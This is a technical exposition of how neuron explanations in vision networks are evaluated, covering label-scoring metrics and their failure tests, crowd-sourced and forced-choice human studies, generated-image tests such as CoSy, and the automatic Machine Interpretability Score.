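Many real labelling errors are descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. For example, "bird" is too broad for a unit that responds only to flying birds, and "cat" is too narrow for the polysemantic GoogLeNet channel that also responds to foxes and car bodies.

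### Spoiling a correct label

A good metric should give a lower score when someone makes a correct label too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this into two tests that can be run without knowing what the label's words mean.

The missing-labels test starts with a unit and the concept list for its correct label. The tester changes each 1 in the list to 0 with a probability of one half, which leaves a random subset of the concept, and calculates the score again. The extra-labels test changes zeros to ones instead, each with probability

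$$\frac{|c|}{n - |c|}$$

which doubles the number of ones on average. For the wheel channel, this would falsely mark about 2% of the 9,800 photographs without a wheel.

The researchers first rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1, then counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if the score fell by that much for over 90% of units in both tests. They used real units from eight settings, six with vision models and two with language models. They also simulated ideal units that match a concept exactly, for concepts present in anywhere from about half of the images to 1 in 10,000.

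Of the 18 metrics, only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1 clearly passed. The table gives the average share of real units whose score fell, for these five and some of the others:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
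| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

Recall never falls in the extra-labels test, because marking more images as wheels can't reduce the share of activating images with that mark. The usual human study, in which raters judge whether a label fits a unit's top-activating images, measures only recall. This is a serious problem because such a study can't detect a label that is too broad.

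AUC and MAD fail because most concepts are rare. Suppose an ideal unit matches a concept present in 0.1% of images, about as common as one ImageNet class. Doubling the number of labels by adding false ones halves the IoU, but AUC drops by only 0.0008 because the false labels fall on a tiny fraction of the inactive images. Removing half of the correct labels lowers MAD by only 0.0003. The average activation of the images that stay labeled doesn't change, and the images that lose their labels join an unlabeled group a thousand times larger, so they hardly affect its average. For a concept present in 10% of images, AUC would drop by 0.084 and MAD by 0.035, which is easy to detect.

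Inverse AUC has the same weakness as MAD. The framework classes the forced-choice test as close to AUC.

Adding random images to the top-activating ones doesn't solve the problem. Correlation scores calculated on 25 images from the top 0.2% and 25 chosen at random fell for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test.

Removing or adding different shares of labels hardly changed the verdicts. Some percentages moved considerably when real categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific, replaced the random subsets and supersets, but the five recommended metrics still passed.

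### Choosing among the metrics that pass

Correlation is the safest of the five metrics for a convolutional classifier. The table gives averages, but in the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, IoU and F1 fell for only 57% of units in the missing-labels test, while correlation fell for 99%. IoU did very well on the hidden channels of ResNet-50, but the researchers had defined the "correct" label for these channels as the one with the highest IoU, which gave that metric an advantage.

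Correlation also came first in a separate comparison on units with known concepts, such as the output unit for each class. The researchers used each metric to score every pairing of a unit with a label, then measured how well it ranked the correct pairings above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and IoU 0.81, compared with 0.70 for MAD and 0.67 for recall.

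Passing the tests is necessary but doesn't prove that a metric is good. Cosine similarity passes, but its result on units trained to detect bird attributes fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the researchers added 1 to every activation. This shift doesn't matter functionally, since the next layer could cancel it. Correlation is unaffected because it subtracts the mean.

The ranking is also based mostly on output units, and hidden channels may behave differently. Even a reliable metric does not compensate for errors in the concept list.

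### Showing raters the whole range

Correlation is expensive to measure with human raters because it needs a judgement on every image. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) estimates that evaluating one label for one unit costs about $600 when three raters judge each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

A small random sample won't do. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, 90 images drawn at random will include no example of it about 91% of the time, and the correlation can't then be calculated. The researchers instead used importance sampling, which favours the most informative images and corrects for the bias afterwards. They chose image $x_i$ with a probability

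$$q(x_i) \propto \big|\tilde a_i \, \tilde c_i + 0.001\big|$$

where $\tilde a_i$ is the unit's activation and $\tilde c_i$ is SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present, both measured in standard deviations from their means. An image is therefore likely to be in the sample if both values are far from average. The small constant gives the others some chance too.

The calculation then multiplies each image's contribution by $1/(n\,q(x_i))$. An image that was 50 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling therefore counts one fiftieth as much. This weighting prevents the bias that comes from simply mixing top and random images. In simulations and a small trial with real raters, the method needed about one thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

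The other difficulty is that raters make mistakes. In the trial, they were wrong 13% of the time. If 10 images in 10,000 contain a lizard, raters with that error rate would correctly identify about 9 of them and wrongly report a lizard in about 1,300 other images.

The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the votes with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, two votes for "lizard" raise the probability to only 31%. Using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. Together, the two methods cut the estimated cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720.

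For that study, two raters judged each of 90 images for every label. It covered 100 random units from the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and compared five labelling methods. The scores are average correlations:

| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, 1% prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
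| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, even though it normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts and here could use only one. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models, did no better overall than the simpler methods. Both rely mainly on strong activations, and the quality of their labels varied more from unit to unit.

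The size of the lead is less certain. Linear Explanations uses SigLIP in producing its labels, so the columns with the 1% prior are the fairer comparison. In those columns it leads by only 0.02 on ResNet-50 and 0.03 on ViT-B/16, and each average has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02.

All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.211 means that the label accounts for less than 5% of the variation in a unit's activation, although rater errors probably reduce the figure somewhat. One word may not be enough to describe a unit. In an automatic version of the test, which replaced the raters with SigLIP, Linear Explanations based on class labels scored 0.18 on ResNet-50 with one concept per unit and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts per unit.

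On the same automatic test, Network Dissection scored 0.12 and Mu and Andreas's logical formulas scored 0.14. The researchers suggest that Broden lacks concepts that matter in late ImageNet layers, such as animal species. They also suggest that these methods might do better in earlier layers or in networks trained on places.

### Testing labels on generated images

If no dataset has annotations for a label, an evaluator can make images of it. *CoSy*, by Kopf and colleagues, uses a text-to-image model to generate usually 50 images from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The evaluator then records the unit's average activation on each of these images and on each image in a control set of ordinary photographs.

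The last step is to compare the two groups. If $A_1$ holds the $m$ activations on generated images and $A_0$ the $n$ activations on control images, the scores are

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{u \in A_0} \sum_{v \in A_1} \mathbb{1}[u < v], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar A_1 - \bar A_0}{s_0}$$

where $s_0$ is the standard deviation of the control activations.

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output units, whose correct labels are known. On four ImageNet classifiers, three of them convolutional, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Generated images activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

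It is much easier to tell a correct label from a random one than from one that is slightly too narrow. *CoSy*'s AUC is inverse AUC in NeuronEval's terms, and both inverse AUC and MAD fail the missing-labels test. Suppose a unit responds to all dogs but has the label "beagle". Every generated image of a beagle will activate the unit, and few control photographs will show dogs, so the label will get an excellent score.

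The two kinds of score can differ widely, as they do for CLIP-Dissect. For units in the last stage of ResNet-50, its labels had an average AUC of 0.95 in *CoSy* but a correlation of 0.15 to 0.18 in the crowd study. The studies sampled different units, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. CLIP-Dissect's labels evidently describe something that activates the units but miss most of the other things that activate them.

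The image generator can also cause a low score in *CoSy*. MILAN had an AUC of only 0.44 on the same layer, partly because it often produces labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into pictures. All the labelling methods tested did worse in early layers, where units tend to respond to simple patterns that are hard to describe.

The weakness comes from the data as much as from the metrics. Nobody has checked the control photographs for the concept, so the concept list is incomplete. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining them into an F1 score. A model could also estimate whether the concept is present in each image, including the controls.

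Scores based on generated images remain common. *LINE* (2026), a labelling method that uses a language model to refine its descriptions, relies on *CoSy*'s AUC and MAD. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also reports an AUC on generated images, but follows better practice by adding a correlation between the unit's activations and those predicted from its label.

### How many images a score needs

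Even a reliable metric gives unreliable results on too few images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a measured score can be from its true value. For recall, precision and IoU, the error is at most

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability $1 - \delta$. Here $m$ is the number of images in the metric's denominator, which can be far smaller than the dataset. For the share of concept images that activate the unit (precision in NeuronEval, recall in this paper), only images of the concept count. ImageNet's validation set has 50 for each class, so the 95% margin is 0.19. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 184.

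The formula also shows why a label should be tested on images that were not used to choose it. If someone picks the best of 1,000 labels and reports its score on the same images, they have to divide $\delta$ by 1,000, which raises the number of images needed for a margin of 0.1 from 184 to about 530.

Yan and colleagues test whether the label is stable by drawing new images from the original set, with repeats allowed, and running the labelling method again. They do this 100 times, then add labels in order of frequency until the chosen labels account for at least 95 of the runs. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which also produced abstract ones such as "fostering". But resampling can't reveal a bias in the original images, such as two features that always occur together.

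### A procedure for one label

1. Split the images at random into two sets. Use one to write the label and keep the other for testing it.
2. Before looking at the test set, write down the label, one broader and one narrower rival, and how to reduce the activation map to a number. For the pets unit, the rivals would be "animal" and "dog".
3. Record whether each concept is present in the test images, using annotations or a model whose answers people have spot-checked. If people do all the labelling, choose the images by importance sampling and apply the correction.
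4. Calculate the correlation for the label and its rivals. If a rival scores higher, the original label is probably too narrow or too broad.
5. Report recall and precision alongside the correlation. High recall with low precision suggests that the label is too broad, and the reverse suggests that it is too narrow.
6. Resample the test images to get a margin of error for the correlation, and the labelling images to see whether the method keeps choosing the same label.

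## Testing whether people can predict a unit

An evaluator can test whether people can predict a unit, even one without a label, by asking them how it will respond to new images.

These tests are slow and expensive, but scores computed without people can be a poor substitute. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) compared three ways of making heatmaps of the pixels that matter most to a classifier. They hid all but the highest-ranked pixels in photographs of faces and asked 62 people whether each face looked angry or happy. People's accuracy gave a clear ranking of the three methods, but the classifier's accuracy on the same partly hidden faces did not.

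### What a participant sees

The usual method for units is the forced-choice test, which researchers also used to compare channels with learned directions. In a typical trial, the participant sees 20 images. Nine reference images on the right activate the unit very strongly, and nine on the left activate it very weakly. The two in the middle, called query images, are new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the query image that fits the images on the right and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The screen then shows the correct answer.

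Participants don't need to know anything about neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the strongly activating images were the "favorite images" of a computer program. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues asked, "Which image at the center matches the Right References better?"

A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing gives 50%. A participant can answer correctly without understanding the unit. Suppose the images on the right show zebras, striped shirts and barcodes, while those on the left show blank walls and clear skies. The query images are a tiger and a snowfield. Someone who has noticed the stripes will pick the tiger, but so will someone who has noticed only that the images on the right are busier.

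### Photographs and synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues used the test to compare feature visualizations with ordinary photographs as reference images. The query images were always photographs. Their first experiment covered 45 GoogLeNet channels and had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. The second covered 80 channels and had 23 participants, 13 of them without that background.

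| Reference images | Photographs, % correct | Synthetic images, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92 | 82 |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91 | 72 |
| One strong image only, second experiment | 73 | 64 |

Photographs helped more in every condition. In the first experiment, participants also gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to 50%.

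Photographs might seem to have an unfair advantage over synthetic images as explanations, because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the pictures are meant to explain how units respond to natural images. This is reasonable, but synthetic images may still be better at separating features that usually occur together, such as feathers and beaks. The test leaves this open because choosing between two ordinary photographs rarely requires telling such features apart.

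The experts did no better than the lay participants. Researchers had picked some channels because their pictures looked easy to interpret, but these were not significantly easier to predict than random ones. The first experiment included only nine of the picked channels, however. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and their average rating was neutral.

Borowski and colleagues designed the test to get the best performance possible, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. They also admit that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly and couldn't explain how they had done it. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions, which hinted at a problem that later turned out to be serious.

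### Covering part of an image

If feature visualizations isolate what causes a unit to activate, they should help people predict how covering part of an image will change the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on 18 GoogLeNet channels in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch 90 pixels wide, or 40% of the image's width. In one copy they placed the patch where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced the activation least.

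Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes, for example, should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible. Fifty people took part in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | % correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Synthetic images | 67 |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67 |

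Every kind of picture raised accuracy by about 7 points, and none was significantly better than the others. Much of the score came from guesses unrelated to the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the copy whose patch covered the less varied area.

Inattention is unlikely to explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd. Some trials were hard because the two copies activated the channel almost equally, and accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation. A large square is also a crude way to remove one feature. Even so, the experiment does not support the idea that synthetic images are especially good at revealing causes.

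### How the network processes synthetic images

One possible reason is that synthetic images affect the network differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using the units in GoogLeNet's last layer, which each stand for a known class. They made a feature visualization for each class, ran it through the network, and compared the activations in every earlier layer with those for photographs.

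The comparison uses three rank correlations between activation patterns. The first, $r_{\text{same}}$, is the average for two photographs of the same class, such as two cats. For photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza, the average is $r_{\text{diff}}$. Finally, $r_{\text{vis}}$ compares photographs of a class with its feature visualization. Rescaling gives

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

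which is 1 if the synthetic cat resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a pizza does.

Similarity was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers would be harmless, since a synthetic image can have unusual colours or textures and still show the right object. But the mismatch extended to middle layers that other researchers describe as responding to complex patterns and parts of objects.

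Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images. Their evidence is strong for the units they tested, but hidden channels might give different results. Although failing the check is a reason to distrust a visualization, one that passes could still be unfaithful, because similar activations in a late layer can arise in different ways.

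More generally, the images that activate a unit most and least may not show how it responds to other images. Suppose two units both have their maximum activation, 10, for a striped test pattern and their minimum, 0, for a grey square. One could have an activation of 9 for a zebra and the other 1, and nobody could tell which was which from the two extreme images. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the images at a unit's maximum and minimum, and the activations there, can't guarantee a better prediction for other images than always guessing the midpoint of the range. The only exceptions are very simple functions.

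The theorem rules out a guarantee, but people can still predict a unit's behavior in practice. Those who saw synthetic images chose correctly 72% to 82% of the time in the forced-choice test. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses about a unit, but not to confirm them, and always looking at dataset images as well. Those images usually come from the extremes of the unit's activation too, so they have a similar limitation.

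### Nine networks, from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the forced-choice test to find out whether larger networks have more interpretable units. They compared nine networks, seven of them convolutional. The largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million weights, about 13 times as many as GoogLeNet, the smallest. The training sets ranged from about 1 million images to 400 million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

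With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Networks that were larger or had larger training sets did not have more interpretable units, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer trained on ImageNet scored slightly below GoogLeNet. The networks classified from about 60% to 85% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret.

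The researchers chose a sample size to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered important in practice. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but it could easily have missed a difference of 2 or 3 points.

Synthetic images helped people less than photographs did in all seven networks where both were tested. The researchers didn't make synthetic images for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to do so. Synthetic images worked noticeably better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images than for the standard version, but photographs were still far more helpful.

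### Less extreme query images

Even a high score, such as 80%, describes only a very small part of a unit's behaviour. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues took the strongly activating reference and query images from the top 200 or so of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, less than 0.02% of them.

Harder versions of the test, run on a standard ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP, used the same reference images but less extreme queries. In the easiest of these versions, the strongly activating query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so about 12,800 training images still activated the unit more. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs fell further when queries came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that scored high in the original test didn't necessarily do so in the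 harder versions.

This fits the earlier finding that labels based on a unit's strongest activations often fail to describe its other activations. But the units aren't necessarily hard to understand. Suppose a unit responds only to lizards, which appear in 0.1% of images. A query image from its 99th percentile contains no lizard, so even people who have correctly understood the unit would have to guess.

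Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether strong and moderate activations might reflect different kinds of behaviour. They plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of strongly activating images. This makes such a difference less likely, but a group containing only 0.1% of images would be hard to see in the plot. It would help to report the difference in activation between the two query images at each percentile, since a small difference makes the choice hard even for someone with a perfect description of the unit.

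### Choosing correctly without useful references

In May 2026, Colin and colleagues reported that a shortcut called elimination makes forced-choice scores from different networks hard to compare. People using this shortcut reject a query image because it resembles the weakly activating ones.

To measure how much this helps, Colin and colleagues kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. People can learn almost nothing from these replacements about what activates the unit, so they should have scored 50% if the test measured only that understanding.

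| Network | Published score | Score with uninformative references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points |

Both baselines were significantly above 50%, with 95% confidence intervals of 58.1% to 62.0% for ResNet-50 and 51.3% to 55.9% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had the higher published score, but ViT-B/32 scored further above its own baseline, so subtracting the baselines reverses the ranking of the two networks.

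The new order is not secure either, because it depends on how the baseline enters the calculation. A common correction for guessing divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\frac{83 - 60}{100 - 60} \approx 0.58, \qquad \frac{80 - 53.6}{100 - 53.6} \approx 0.57$$

The two networks are practically equal by this measure. Sampling error in the two baselines also makes the difference between the networks uncertain by about 3 points, which is about as large as the difference itself. The control is convincing evidence that raw scores from different networks aren't comparable, but it doesn't establish which network is more interpretable.

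The weakly activating images are probably the main source of the problem. Borowski and colleagues' participants scored close to chance when they saw only the two query images, so the queries alone revealed little, at least for GoogLeNet. Knowing what a unit responds to least is informative, but it isn't what people usually mean by understanding a unit, and it isn't enough to support a label.

### Clicking on the feature and describing it

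Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants can't answer by ruling out a wrong option. In both, participants first see a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

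In the localizability task, participants see a new photograph and click where they think the feature is. The score depends on the photograph's own heatmap, which they don't see. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked pixel's, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value no higher than the heatmap's mean. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

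A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and one on the hottest pixel scores 1.

Suppose a feature responds to a dog's ear, so most of the heatmap is cool and 80% of the pixels are below the mean. A participant clicks near the edge of the ear, on a pixel hotter than 95% of the image. The score is

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.95 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.875$$

If they had clicked on the dog's back, at a pixel hotter than only 60% of the image, the score would have been 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.375.

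Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicks don't average 0.5 on every heatmap. A random click is equally likely to have any value of $p$, so its expected score is

$$0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$$

Random guessing scores 0.5 when half of the pixels are below the mean, but only 0.35 in the dog example. It therefore scores lower on concentrated features than on diffuse ones, so comparisons between networks should include a measured or simulated baseline.

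In the semanticity task, participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues score the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description fits the images. To measure this, they cut out the region around the peak of each of the nine heatmaps, use CLIP to compare each region with the description, and average the similarities. Descriptions paired with the wrong features score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model that compares sentences.

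The agreement and plausibility scores can differ. If everyone describes a feature that responds to grass as "dog", agreement will be high, but plausibility should be lower because the cut-out regions show mostly grass. Low agreement and low confidence together suggest that the pictures are ambiguous.

### Results for six vision transformers

The main study covers only features from the final layer of six vision transformers, so it doesn't show how convolutional classifiers would score. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and the researchers selected ones that mattered for the networks' predictions. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned from labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which learn from very large datasets for general use. After quality checks, the analysis included about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the median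 localizability, plausibility and agreement for each network, and the average confidence:

| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3% | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0% | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

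ViT-B scored higher on localizability, plausibility and agreement than all four foundation models, which are about the same size. The smaller ViT-S scored only slightly higher than CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability.

Networks that did well on one task generally did well on the other. Across the six networks, localizability had a correlation of 0.84 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Colin and colleagues suggest that either task alone may be enough in future studies, which would save money. But six networks is a small sample, and a strong correlation between averages doesn't mean that the two tasks give similar results for individual features. Colin and colleagues give examples of features that people could locate but not describe, and the reverse.

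Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, so an evaluator can't substitute people's feeling of understanding for a test. Confidence correlated only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. In Zimmermann and colleagues' forced-choice study, confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks when the references were photographs, but for at most two networks when the references were synthetic.

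Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher on localizability, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The scoring formula can't easily explain this, since random clicks usually score lower on such features. A concentrated heatmap probably makes it easier to see what the images have in common.

Both tasks rely on other models to score people's answers. When Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a different heatmap method, every network's localizability fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S dropped from second to fourth. For plausibility, they rescored the answers with six other models that compare images with text, and ViT-B scored higher than the four foundation models every time.

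Neither task requires a vision transformer. An evaluator could test a channel in a convolutional classifier by making heatmaps for that channel and using the same instructions and formulas.

### Designing a test

For every network or layer compared in a forced-choice test, the evaluator should measure a baseline by running some trials with uninformative references, and report those scores next to the main results. The baseline also affects whether a single unit passes. With 30 answers, a unit needs 20 correct to beat a 50% guessing rate at the usual 5% significance level (one-sided), but 23 to beat a 60% baseline. Leaving out the weakly activating images should reduce the problem, though people will probably score lower.

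How to sample units at random depends on what the sample has to represent. Zimmermann and colleagues first picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, which gives every layer equal weight even if some have many more channels. This suits a comparison of whole networks, but the result is not the average over all of a network's units.

Each unit also needs several sets of images, because one pair of queries may be unusually easy. Zimmermann and colleagues used ten sets per unit and got three answers for each. No image should be used as both a reference and a query. At least one condition should use less extreme queries, so that the score doesn't depend entirely on the top few hundred images.

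Online participants sometimes click without looking, so the evaluator should decide before the study which responses to exclude. Most studies include practice trials and a few catch trials where the answer is obvious, for example because the query image is a copy of one of the references. Zimmermann and colleagues excluded people who failed more than one of five catch trials, spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions, or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time. They also set limits on the total time. Of their 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed all the checks, so a study may need to collect nearly twice as many responses as it will use.

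The number of answers needed per unit depends on whether the goal is to judge a single channel or a whole layer. For a single channel, 30 answers give a standard error of at most 9 percentage points. For a whole layer, testing more units is better than collecting more answers per unit, and varying the images also helps. In a pilot study with 80 DINOv2 neurons, Colin and colleagues estimated the average score from subsets of the data. With one image per neuron, going from one answer to three reduced the standard deviation of the estimate only from 0.038 to 0.028, while using ten images per neuron with one answer each reduced it to 0.008.

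Even an efficient design can cover only a small part of a network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with their method would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

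## Scoring units automatically

Modern networks have far more units than GoogLeNet, so researchers have looked for ways to score units without human participants. They usually use a second neural network that measures how similar two images are. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) used one to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The computation takes about 1,000 hours on graphics processors, and they estimate that human tests on the same scale would cost over a billion dollars.

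A similarity network measures only how close a unit's top-activating images are to each other, which is a proxy for whether a person could understand the unit. The proxy is imperfect because a person can often see what the images have in common even if they look quite different.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

MIS automates the forced-choice test. In the formulas, $E^+$ is the set of nine strongly activating references in a task, $E^-$ is the set of nine weakly activating references, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the two queries.

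DreamSim, the similarity network, turns each image into a list of numbers and compares two lists by their cosine similarity. Its developers tuned it on people's judgements of which images look alike. The first step is to average a query's similarity to each set of references:

$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e \in E} f(q, e)$$

The next is to calculate how much closer the query is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

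$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

The task is easy if $\Delta$ is much larger for the strongly activating query than for the other. A sigmoid function converts the gap into the probability of a correct choice:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{0.16}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 tasks with different images.

The published MIS formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing, which is almost certainly a mistake. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 4 and the score can't exceed σ(0.16 × 4), or about 0.65, yet the 835 networks have average scores between about 0.80 and 0.91. Dividing by 0.16 produces scores in that range from realistic similarities. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, has the same formula, so anyone who reimplements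 MIS should check the constant against human scores.

Take the stripes unit again, with a tiger and a snowfield as the queries, and suppose the similarities are as follows:

| Query | Similarity to strong references | Similarity to weak references | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Snowfield | 0.18 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

Dividing the gap of 0.47 by 0.16 gives about 2.94, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. Multiplying by 0.16 instead would give a probability of 0.52. If 15 tasks have a probability of 0.95 and the other five have 0.55, the unit's MIS is 0.85.

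### How well MIS predicts human scores

Zimmermann and colleagues compared MIS with the human scores from their 2023 study, which cover 767 units in nine networks. They fitted only the formula's constant to human answers, using a random 5% of these units.

Averaged over units, MIS had a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores. This correlation covers 14 experimental conditions, because the researchers had tested two of the networks in several settings. People scored about 80% on every network in the standard test, so much of the variation probably comes from the harder settings and not from differences between networks, which makes the correlation less impressive. Two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, did equally well on these averages.

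A method can reproduce average human scores almost perfectly and still score individual units inaccurately. For individual units, the correlation between MIS and human scores was 0.80 when MIS used DreamSim, about 0.70 with DISTS and only about 0.5 with LPIPS.

The correlation of 0.80 is close to the best possible result. Each human score comes from about 30 answers, so it contains some random error that no method could predict. The researchers simulated new sets of answers and estimated that this error limits the correlation to about 0.82. A better automatic score might therefore look no better than MIS until someone collects more human answers.

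They also tested MIS on units that people had not yet judged. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 in both networks, while the low-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They gave the usual forced-choice test to 236 participants, who did significantly better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and significantly worse on the low-scoring units than on random ones. The human averages were also close to the predicted values.

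This is the best evidence for MIS, because the predictions were made before the answers were collected. The correlation over these new units was 0.85, but choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation, so this result doesn't show that MIS can distinguish between two units in the middle of the range.

### Elimination in the formula

MIS can benefit from elimination, as rearranging the gap shows:

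$$\big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^-, E^+)\big] + \big[s(q^-, E^-) - s(q^+, E^-)\big]$$

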